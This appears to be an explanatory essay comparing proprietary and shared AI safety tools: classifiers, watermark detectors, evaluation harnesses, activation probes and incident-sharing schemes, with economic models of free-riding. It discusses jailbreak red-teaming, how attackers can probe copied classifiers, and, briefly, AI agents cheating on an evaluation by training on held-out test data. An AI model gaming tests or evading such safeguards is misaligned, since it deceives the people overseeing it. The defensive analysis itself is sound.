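# Proprietary versus interoperable safety infrastructure across competing AI developers

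## Safety tools and the ways they can be shared

AI safety infrastructure is the software, data and services that people use to test AI systems, block their misuse and record their failures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that build the most capable models each maintain a good deal of it. Some of it is proprietary, meaning that one company owns it, runs it and decides who may see it. Some is interoperable, meaning that it can exchange data or work with other companies' tools through a common format or interface. Some is pooled, meaning that several companies rely on the same data, tool or service. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much of this infrastructure competing companies should share, and the answer may well differ from one tool to the next.

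### Four kinds of tool

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or an output as allowed or disallowed under a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the older way to build one, which is to train a model on thousands of examples that people have marked safe or unsafe. Such a classifier learns the boundary from the examples without being given the policy itself, so a new policy requires new training. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take in both the policy and the content and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy. They take more time and computing power, and OpenAI has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples perform better. Developers mostly run classifiers themselves, alongside the model, because a classifier has to block an answer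 before the user reads it.

A content detector checks whether AI made a text, image, sound or video, often by looking for a hidden mark. Google's mark, SynthID, is an invisible watermark that the generating system embeds in its output. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the public detector takes an uploaded image, video or audio file and looks for marks from Google and from partners that include OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. OpenAI's own checker looks for the watermark and for metadata about the file's origin. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because people can sometimes strip both. Google also sells developers access to a detector that goes beyond hidden marks and, as InfoQ (2026) reported, analyses noise patterns and other traces in the pixels.

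An evaluation harness gives a model test tasks, runs its tools and scores the results. What comes out is a number, and the number depends on a string of choices built into the harness. One example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a system card being the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. PostTrainBench Lite tests whether an AI agent can carry out a piece of AI research. The harness hands the agent a small pretrained model, one H100 GPU (a data-centre chip), internet access and five hours, and the agent has to make the small model better at a set benchmark. The score is

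$$\text{clamp}\left(\frac{S_{\text{trial}}-S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{instruct}}-S_{\text{base}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where $S_{\text{base}}$ is the small model's result before the agent touched it, $S_{\text{trial}}$ its result afterwards, and $S_{\text{instruct}}$ the result of a reference version that has already been through instruction training. "Clamp" keeps the answer between 0 and 1. If the three results were 20%, 50% and 60%, the agent would score 0.75. A second AI model then looks for cheating, such as training on the held-out test data, and gives any run that cheated a zero. The full version of the same test allows ten hours instead of five, so a score means little without the settings behind it. Developers run harnesses before they release a model. So do outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, both of which tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

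An incident database is an organised record of harms, failures and near misses involving AI systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one based on news articles. For each article, it provides a short AI-generated summary and a label of incident or hazard, with an explanation. A typical entry, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), covers the launch of a model that can hack well-protected systems. A database built from news holds only what reporters found out. A developer's private record can also draw on users' conversations with its models, but outsiders cannot search it.

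### One attempt at misuse, step by step

Suppose someone who is not a recognized security professional opens an OpenAI account and tries to get GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, to find flaws in a bank's live payment system and chain them into a working attack. The model's system card describes most of the barriers that person would face.

The first safeguard is the user's account, which starts with default access. Security researchers can verify their identity and apply to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens some restrictions for defensive work in authorised environments, but this user has no credentials to support an application. If they came in through another company's app, that company could attach an identifier to their traffic so that OpenAI could act against them without affecting the app's other users. A rival developer has little use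 for OpenAI's account system, but it could use the signs OpenAI uses to recognise a known attacker, because the same person can open an account elsewhere the next day.

The user's message then reaches a fast topical classifier, which checks only whether the conversation touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, not whether it is harmful, and passes anything relevant on for closer inspection. A classifier that reads only text could work with any company's model, and a rival could also train its own on the same labelled examples. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes turning each uploaded image into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and comparing it with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Hash lists are even simpler to share because they work the same way with any company's model.

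If the message gets through, the model may still refuse, because OpenAI trained it to. This behavior is part of the model, so a rival cannot extract it, but a rival could train its own model on the same dangerous prompts.

While Sol writes its answer, another set of classifiers monitors the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally. If the pattern suggests that something harmful is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, so another developer could copy the method but would have to build the classifiers again. The separate check uses a "safety reasoner", similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies the answer using a written list of threats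 and blocks it if the risk is high. This check is easier to share, because both the list and a reasoner of this type would work on another company's outputs.

Developers decide separately how a system should respond when a classifier flags a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when Claude Fable 5's classifier flags a biology request, the system hands it to a less capable model. Two companies could therefore run the same classifier and treat the same user quite differently.

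If our user keeps trying to chain exploits, the account can cross a threshold that triggers a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, since automated systems can miss intent. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user, who may appeal. A ban applies only to OpenAI's services. Reviewers are bound by confidentiality rules, so the conversations are the hardest part of the chain to share with other developers, while a description of the method with the user's data removed is much easier to share.

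That description is the start of an incident record. If the user got past the safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, the record would cover how the trick worked, what it let the user do and how the company fixed it. Other developers could try the same trick on their own models within hours. They would also want to know how serious it was, and Anthropic has drafted a common severity scale for this. It scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The sum gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with an imagined jailbreak that gets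 a model to find Log4Shell, a real software flaw. The jailbreak would get level 0 today, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, but it would have rated as more severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw then.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes two ways to share the record. The Forum is an industry non-profit through which several leading developers share information about threats and vulnerabilities. "Information sharing" is the continuing exchange of findings, usually voluntary and in several directions. "Incident reporting" is a formal notice to a public authority, usually compulsory, once an event meets a set definition. A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (the Findings Exchange), would add another channel between companies.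 Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) put it forward for public comment. The Findings Exchange would require members to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and to keep detailed records of them, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported.

### Five things to share

Developers can share a format, data, a tool, a running service or a rule-setting institution, and some of these tie developers to one another much more closely than others.

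A format is an agreement about how to write something down. Anthropic's severity scale is a draft format. C2PA, an open standard for embedding a record of origin in a media file, is more settled. OpenAI uses it for the images its systems generate, and camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting it too. None of them has to run the others' software, and each can replace its own tools without telling the others.

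Data, tools and services are easiest to tell apart in child protection, where all three already exist. For data, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to lists of hashes from NCMEC, the American centre for missing and exploited children. Meta's PDQ, a technology for matching image hashes, is a tool. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers a service that does the matching for small companies. A company that takes only the data still picks its own software, but it inherits any mistakes in the list. A company that takes a tool gets its own copy of the code or the weights (the learned numbers in a trained model) and, depending on the licence, can alter it, but it also inherits the tool's blind spots. Once others have the weights, the original maker cannot easily take them back, and ROOST, a non-profit that promotes open tools for online safety, welcomed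 gpt-oss-safeguard as a resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back".

A tool can also be shared as a service, which its operator runs and can improve for all users at once. But the operator can shut it down, change its terms or, unless the design prevents it, see what users send. Google's SynthID detector is one such service, even though the watermarks it finds may be in OpenAI's images.

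Developers can share decisions through an institution, which can decide which events members must report, who may join and what counts as an adequate test. The Standards Authority, a self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would be one example. Agreements between rivals at any of these levels must also comply with antitrust law.

Companies can share a safety classifier while keeping separate policies, or share only an output format while using different classifiers. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gives the examples of a video-game forum that writes a policy against posts about cheating and a review site that writes one against fake reviews. Both would run the same weights, and each would get verdicts under its own rules. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a software library that lets programmers call a safety classifier through a standard interface. Its documentation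 page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the model ends its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE, which the library translates into a standard output object. A third site could put a different classifier behind the same output object without changing the rest of its software.

### Some terms, and four positions

Several ideas from economics and engineering recur in the argument over sharing. Network effects occur when a tool or standard becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it. For example, a watermark detector is more useful when more image generators embed the watermark. Network effects can lead to lock-in, where switching to another tool or standard is so difficult or expensive that users stay with a worse one. Fragmentation is the opposite problem, where incompatible tools or records prevent comparison, combination or reuse. For example, if two incident databases define "incident" differently,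 nobody can add up their entries.

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A published description of a jailbreak is close to a public good. Private companies tend to produce too little of a public good because others can benefit from it without paying.

Correlated failure is when several systems fail on the same input because they share a component, training data or design. It can happen inside one company as easily as between companies. OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that a prompt that gets past one will not automatically get past the other.

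Supporters of common tools and pooled data argue that developers should build and maintain core safety tools together and share what they learn about attacks, so that each company benefits from the others' discoveries. Supporters of separate development want each company to build its own tools, because defences work best when they fit a particular model and because an attacker who beat a shared tool could beat it at every company. Supporters of common formats want developers to agree on how to describe threats, tests and incidents but otherwise keep their tools separate. Supporters of public control argue that governments or other publicly accountable bodies, rather than developers, should set the rules for safety infrastructure and oversee its most important parts.

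## The case for common tools and pooled data

Supporters of common tools first point to the work companies waste by building the same safety tools separately. The chat platform Discord used to buy some of its abuse detection from a start-up, Smyte. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers half an hour after announcing the deal, so Discord had to build a replacement. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025) recounts that Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, saw that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same things, each as private code. In interviews for ROOST, the open-tools non-profit, safety engineers described building a tool, often leaving it half finished, and starting again at their next company. Two ROOST staff members, Blaede and Bertucio, echoed this complaint in the title of their talk, *Stop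 Reinventing in Isolation*.

Attackers can also switch to a rival's model if one company blocks a way of getting its model to attack banks and the rival does not. The block protects the first company's reputation, but the bank is no safer. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, adds that companies racing one another are tempted to cut corners on safety, and argues that working together would give each a stake in the others' standards. He wants them to test each other's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, and even share computing power so that shortages don't displace safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released.

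Safety systems are also expensive to build and run. In some recent launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. A small company has less to spend and fewer people to build such a system. *Coop 1.0*, from the non-profit ROOST, argues that many small platforms have no real options because commercial safety software is too expensive and they lack the engineers to write their own.

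### Weakest links and best shots

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian offers a way to tell these situations apart, building on Jack Hirshleifer's earlier work on how individual efforts combine to protect a group. Varian uses city walls as an example. In the "total effort" case, there is one wall, and its strength depends on the builders' combined work. In the "weakest link" case, only the smallest effort counts, because the enemy will come over the lowest point. In the "best shot" case, there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

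When companies share the flaws they find in AI models, one discovery can protect everyone, so the search is close to a best-shot problem. Attackers who can pick any provider can pick the least protected one, which creates a weakest-link problem. Varian shows that in the best-shot case, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does any work, and the rest free-ride on it. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing party.

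Varian's model gives a precise reason to help small developers. A party that values protection at $v$ and pays $c$ for each unit of effort $x$ adds effort until $vP'(x)=c$, where $P$ is the probability that the defence holds. In the weakest-link case, the party with the highest $c/v$ sets the level for everyone. A free tool lowers that party's $c$ and so can raise the whole group's protection, while extra spending by the best-defended company achieves nothing. However, the model assumes that every party loses something when the defence fails. A company whose AI model helps someone rob a bank may bear little of the loss, in which case its $v$ is low and it may not adopt even a free tool.

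### Five firms looking for one flaw

Suppose five companies' models have the same flaw, and each company has a 0.2 chance of finding it in a given month. A company that knows about the flaw can fix it. If they work alone, each has a 0.2 chance of protection. If they share, they all get the fix unless all five miss the flaw, so the chance is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5=1-0.8^5\approx0.67$$

Each company is more than three times as likely to be safe, with no extra searching.

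This assumes that the companies search independently and that a fix for one works for the others. If all five ran identical tests, they would find identical flaws and sharing would add nothing. In an intermediate case, suppose that no company's methods can detect one half of all flaws, and that each company has a 0.4 chance of finding any given flaw in the other half. Each still finds a fifth of all flaws on average, but sharing now gives a 0.46 chance of protection instead of 0.67. Companies therefore gain most from sharing with others that search differently.

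Sharing also gives each company less reason to search. If a company working alone stops searching, its chance of protection falls from 0.2 to zero. If it stops while the other four keep searching and sharing, its chance falls only from 0.67 to 0.59, and it saves the cost of its search. If all five cut back until each has a 0.1 chance of success, sharing still gives them a 0.41 chance of protection. But if free-riding pushes each company's chance of success, $p$, below about 0.044, where $1-(1-p)^5=0.2$, they are all worse protected than when each worked alone.

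Suppose that searching for a flaw costs a company 15% of the damage the flaw would do to it. Searching is worthwhile if no other company is doing it, and still worthwhile if one other is, because a second search raises the chance of protection by 0.16. A third search adds only 0.128, which doesn't justify the cost. So two companies search, three free-ride, and all five have a 0.36 chance of protection, compared with 0.2 from a single search. The danger is that each company waits for the others and nobody searches.

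### When firms choose what to share

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, studied a similar temptation among firms that can adjust both how much they spend and how much they share. The US government was then encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, where firms could exchange reports of attacks. In the model, firm $i$ chooses its security spending $x_i$ to minimise

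$$P_i(x_i,\theta_jx_j)L_i+x_i$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of a breach, $L_i$ is the loss from one, $x_j$ is the other firm's spending and $\theta_j$ is the portion of its security information that the other firm shares.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two identical firms would each spend $10 alone. If each shares half of what it learns, each will spend $6.67 and get the equivalent of another $3.33 from its partner. Both are as secure as before but spend a third less.

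In other versions, sharing also changes the chance of a breach. In one of the paper's examples, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 when its partner starts sharing, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose. In another example, sharing makes breaches less likely. Both firms' total expected costs fall as long as someone enforces the sharing at no cost.

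If each firm can choose how much to share, though, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. When one firm shares more, its partner needs to spend less on security and so has less to share in return. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. That fits the prediction, although they describe the evidence available at the time as largely anecdotal. Their model counts only the losses of the firms that share, so it understates the value of sharing to society where AI misuse mostly hurts outsiders. Companies also have less reason of their own to share in those cases.

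Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, got a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two competitors decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Customers have more confidence in a firm when they know that its rival is sharing security information with it, so sharing increases demand. Under certain conditions, when one firm shares or invests more, the other's best response is to do more as well. The incentive is stronger for larger firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes. Firms with close substitutes gain the most from softer price competition, which sharing can produce in this model. Customers may therefore pay for some of the benefit through higher prices.

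Sharing also risks driving customers away if news of a firm's breach leaks outside the group. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a security company that cut ties with CERT, a US government-sponsored reporting centre, in 2003 after accusing it of passing vulnerability reports to third parties. Because of this risk, firms in the model never share everything, and they share nothing if customers give them no credit for sharing. I expect a bank choosing an AI supplier to care about sharing arrangements much more than someone using a free chatbot, so the hopeful result probably applies better to business customers.

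### ROOST

Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox launched ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was also a founding partner. Platformer reported $27 million in funding, while ROOST says $28 million. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among the partners at launch. ROOST supplies the tools, and each platform writes its own content rules.

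Much of ROOST's software began inside other companies. Discord donated Osprey, a system for investigating abuse and acting on it automatically, and ROOST acquired Coop, a console for human reviewers, from Cove (François, *ROOST in Review*, 2025). Coop can also send reports of child sexual abuse material directly to NCMEC.

The social network Bluesky uses ROOST's tool Osprey to catch accounts that spam people with T-shirt advertisements. A rule of about 20 lines labels new accounts from certain countries as spammers if they link to a known spam domain. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* describes how Bluesky's analysts previously had to ask an engineer to change a rule, and can now write rules themselves. The number of new rules rose from 13 a month to 22. Osprey handles more than 45 million events a day for Bluesky, leading to over 100,000 enforcement actions,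 and Bluesky expects to save about $70,000 a year on data storage. One company that adopted Coop, another ROOST tool, estimates that its annual spending on safety tools fell by about 95%. ROOST published all of these figures about its own products and does not name the company behind the 95% estimate.

Adoption of Osprey has continued in 2026. Shen reports in *Osprey 1.1.0* that it handles more than 50 million events a day across organisations such as Bluesky and Discord, but ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* names only Bluesky, Discord and the messaging network Matrix as users. These platforms' use of Osprey shows that platforms will adopt a common tool, but it is weaker evidence that competing AI developers would rely on one.

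ROOST has also pooled much more code than data. Each adopter runs Osprey on its own systems, and ROOST advertises that the data never leaves those systems. If Bluesky spots a new scam, Discord does not automatically learn about it. When Coop 1.0 came out in mid-2026, Coop and Osprey did not yet work together even within one company.

Written policies are easier to share. ROOST hosts "policy packs" that members contribute for others to use with safety classifiers. The Christchurch Call Foundation contributed one on terrorist content, and OpenAI contributed a set for teenagers, covering subjects such as dangerous challenges and violent roleplay. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised on OpenAI's set, says in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that developers are often "starting from scratch" with such policies. OpenAI notes that the set does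 not include all of its internal policies.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the clearest case of a leading AI developer giving away a version of its own safety technology. It follows the same approach as Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements about whether content broke a policy. This training was meant to teach the model to apply policies in general, including ones it first sees at run time. If a verdict looks wrong, a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can read the model's written reasoning, find the sentence in the policy that caused the problem and rewrite it. The larger version, with 117 billion parameters, fits on a single H100 GPU.

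OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two versions with four other models. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once and got credit for an item only if it gave the right answer under every policy. The public tests use F1, a score that combines the share of flagged items that were violations with the share of violations the model caught.

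| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look poor partly because the test is strict. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The extra training helped, since both safeguard models beat the general-purpose models they came from on every test. The smaller safeguard model also slightly outscored gpt-5-thinking, a much more capable model overall, on the internal test. But OpenAI's private tool scored about six percentage points higher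 on that test than the one it gave away.

Besides the speed and cost problems, OpenAI admits that the models can make things up in their written reasoning, such as rules that are not in the policy. The models handle only text. OpenAI tested them in 14 languages, but with general knowledge questions in a chat setting, so the results do not directly measure how well they classify content in Swahili or Bengali. They also tended to do worse than the original models at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one such test, the smaller model scored 0.512, compared with 0.639 for its original. That test also used a chat setting, which is not how OpenAI recommends using the models, but I would still worry about the result because a classifier has to read text written by attackers.

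Companies can now choose other open classifiers, including Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B, which skips written reasoning to give faster and cheaper answers. ROOST acknowledged when announcing that model that the field lacks reliable benchmarks for comparing safety models, so a small developer can get a classifier for free but may still struggle to tell which one is best for its users.

### Dealing with free riders

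Free-riding on finished software does little harm. OpenAI had already developed Safety Reasoner for itself, and another company's use of gpt-oss-safeguard takes nothing away from OpenAI or anyone else. The licence does not require users to give anything back, but ROOST's partners have agreed to contribute code, and Osprey 1.1.0 included work from ten first-time contributors. Paying for ongoing work, such as maintaining the tools and looking for new attacks, is a harder problem.

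One answer is a contribution rule, under which companies must supply findings to receive everyone else's. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, adopted a similar rule for antivirus companies, and the proposed Findings Exchange would require members to disclose certain incidents. In the five-firm example, a rule that kept every company searching at full effort would keep the chance of protection at 0.67. But a company's effort is hard to check. If one new flaw appeared each month, a company with a 0.2 chance of finding each one would have about a one-in-four chance of finding nothing in six months. A rule that counted only findings would penalize a company that was merely unlucky, so the group would need to audit the work, for example by checking what tests each company ran.

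Gordon and colleagues propose financial incentives instead. Each member would pay for the other members' actual losses and receive a fixed payment equal to the losses expected if everyone spent and shared the ideal amount. A firm that held back information would therefore pay for the consequences. In their model, this gives each firm an incentive to do exactly what is best for the group, and the payments cancel out on average. To set the payments, though, the organiser needs to know how likely each firm is to suffer a breach and how much it would lose, and nobody has good estimates of either for AI misuse. They also mention variable membership fees, subsidised insurance and regulation, and warn that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches.

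For weakest-link problems, Varian favours a standard of due care, under which a company is liable for the damage only if it did less than the standard required. Free tools would make such a standard easier for small developers to meet. A strict rule that members contribute research could make it harder, by shutting out companies that have no research team and leaving attackers an easy target. A better rule would admit small developers without a research contribution and require more of large ones, which also gain the most from sharing in Gal-Or and Ghose's model.

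## The case for each developer building its own tools

A tool that works with every company's model cannot depend on any one model's internal workings. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text. A developer can also monitor the numbers its own model computes as it reads and writes, and supporters of separate development argue that some of the best defences rely on those numbers. They also argue that companies should keep their defences secret, be allowed to profit from better safety, and be free to fit their tools to their own products.

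### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind builds probes that catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. The developer picks a layer, runs prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, and saves the lists. Training then finds a weight for each position in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. In the simplest version, the probability of harm is

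$$p=\sigma(w^\top x+b)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. If $p$ passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or sends it for a closer check.

Probes need very little extra computation because the model already computes $x$. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

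The weights work only for the model that produced the activations. A simple model might compute just two numbers per token, the first of which rises when the text is harmful. A harmful prompt gives (3, 1) and a harmless one (0, 1). A probe with weights (2, 0) and $b=-3$ scores them 3 and −3, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.95 and 0.05. A second model might learn the same distinction but store it in the second number, so that the harmful prompt gives (1, 3) and the harmless one (1, 0). The first model's probe scores both prompts −1, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.27, so it cannot distinguish them.

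Models compute thousands of numbers per token, and nothing in training makes two models arrange those numbers in the same way. The lists of numbers often differ in length too. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's Mistral-7B have lists of the same length and the same number of layers, but when Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes directly from one to the other in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the probes did no better than guessing.

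### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were language models and did not use probes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated examples of each kind, which were then translated, paraphrased and rewritten as jailbreaks. Anthropic used these examples to train one language model to check users' inputs and another to check outputs token by token, so that an answer could be stopped partway through.

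Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most dangerous questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, while raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

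The original design classified inputs and outputs separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer alongside the question. This was safer but used more compute, so they put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, and later replaced that first classifier with a probe. In the finished system, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

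| System | Computing overhead (older design = 100) | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that applying the finished system to Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to the computation required. It also advertises an 87% drop in false refusals, from the 0.38% figure from 2025 to 0.05%. But the drop is about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, and the version without a probe refused even less.

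The improvement in security is also less certain than it appears in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two text classifiers either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

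Better evidence for probes is that they tend to make different mistakes from text classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores matched a text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. A probe and a small text classifier together stopped more attacks than two text classifiers did, and used much less compute. A company that used only shared text classifiers would give up that extra protection.

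Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal state than over its output. That may be true, but probes can react to alarming words, as text classifiers do. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The probes did much better on such pairs than a classifier that saw only the text. On a different set of prompts, their lead was sometimes as small as 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

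### Can a probe move to another model?

Researchers have found ways around the mismatch between models. One is to learn a translation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out the mathematics. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are two models' activations on the same text, a fitted map gives $x_A\approx Mx_B+c$, so model A's probe score becomes

$$w^\top x_A+b\approx(M^\top w)^\top x_B+(w^\top c+b)$$

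and $M^\top w$ is a list of weights that works on model B. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports some success with this approach on two tiny models, of 70 million and 160 million parameters. But someone has to see both models' activations to fit the map, and competitors would be reluctant to exchange those.

Bakker and Louizos avoid that problem by describing each prompt by its similarity to a fixed set of "anchor" prompts. Both models process the same anchors, and each new prompt becomes a list of the angles between its activations and the anchors' activations in the same model. Each position in the list refers to the same anchor in every model, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's. A company could send a rival the anchors and the probe without revealing any activations or the model itself.

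In the safety tests, probes had to predict whether another classifier would call the model's answer unsafe. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe answer above a random safe one. On the BeaverTails dataset, anchored probes scored 94.9% on the model they came from and 86.4% after moving to another model in the same group of six. On models outside the group, scores ranged from 57.5% to 79.2%, although these estimates are noisy because the newer models gave few unsafe answers. The losses were also larger when false alarms were held to 10%. Anthropic's system refuses 0.05% of traffic, so a moved probe would have to work at a much stricter setting than 10%.

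Probes transfer much more easily between versions of one model. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and ran them unchanged on two successors of each, and their accuracy barely fell. In earlier work he cites, a similar detector transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. A company that keeps building on one base model can therefore reuse its probes in ways its rivals cannot.

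Building a new probe for each model may not be very expensive either. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open models from five families, with between 32 and a million labelled examples. They measured error as 1 minus AUROC, so that 0.5 is guessing. For Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the error in telling true statements from false ones follows

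$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\bigl(0.5-E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt{N}},\qquad E(N)=0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, $D$ is the number of labels and $B$ is 3,400. $E(N)$ is the lowest error a probe can reach on a model of that size, however many labels it gets. With 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.14 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for a 72-billion-parameter one. Larger models therefore yield better probes from the same labels.

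The same formula fitted other model families, but with different constants. Doubling a model's size multiplied the lowest error by 0.76 in one family and 0.93 in another. When fitted to a family's smaller models, the formula predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A company with several sizes of its own model can use the formula to plan a probe before collecting labels, but it can't safely rely on a rival's constants.

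Most of what goes into a probe is still easy to share. Anthropic trained its probe on the same kind of text examples as its text classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues point out that such data can train several kinds of safeguard. Another developer could run those examples through its own model and fit its own weights. Because each model needs its own probe, developers have a good reason not to share the finished classifier, but that reason doesn't apply to the training examples.

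### Secrecy

Someone who has a copy of a classifier can test it as often as they like without the owner knowing. If the classifier is private, every attempt must go through the company's service, where reviewers may notice a pattern and ban the account. The company can also change a private classifier quickly, while a published copy stays available for study. In a footnote to their paper, Sharma and colleagues say they "omit certain details to preserve system security".

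The argument applies most strongly to text classifiers, which can run without the model. A probe is of little use without the model activations it reads, so an outsider can learn much less from a copy if the model is private.

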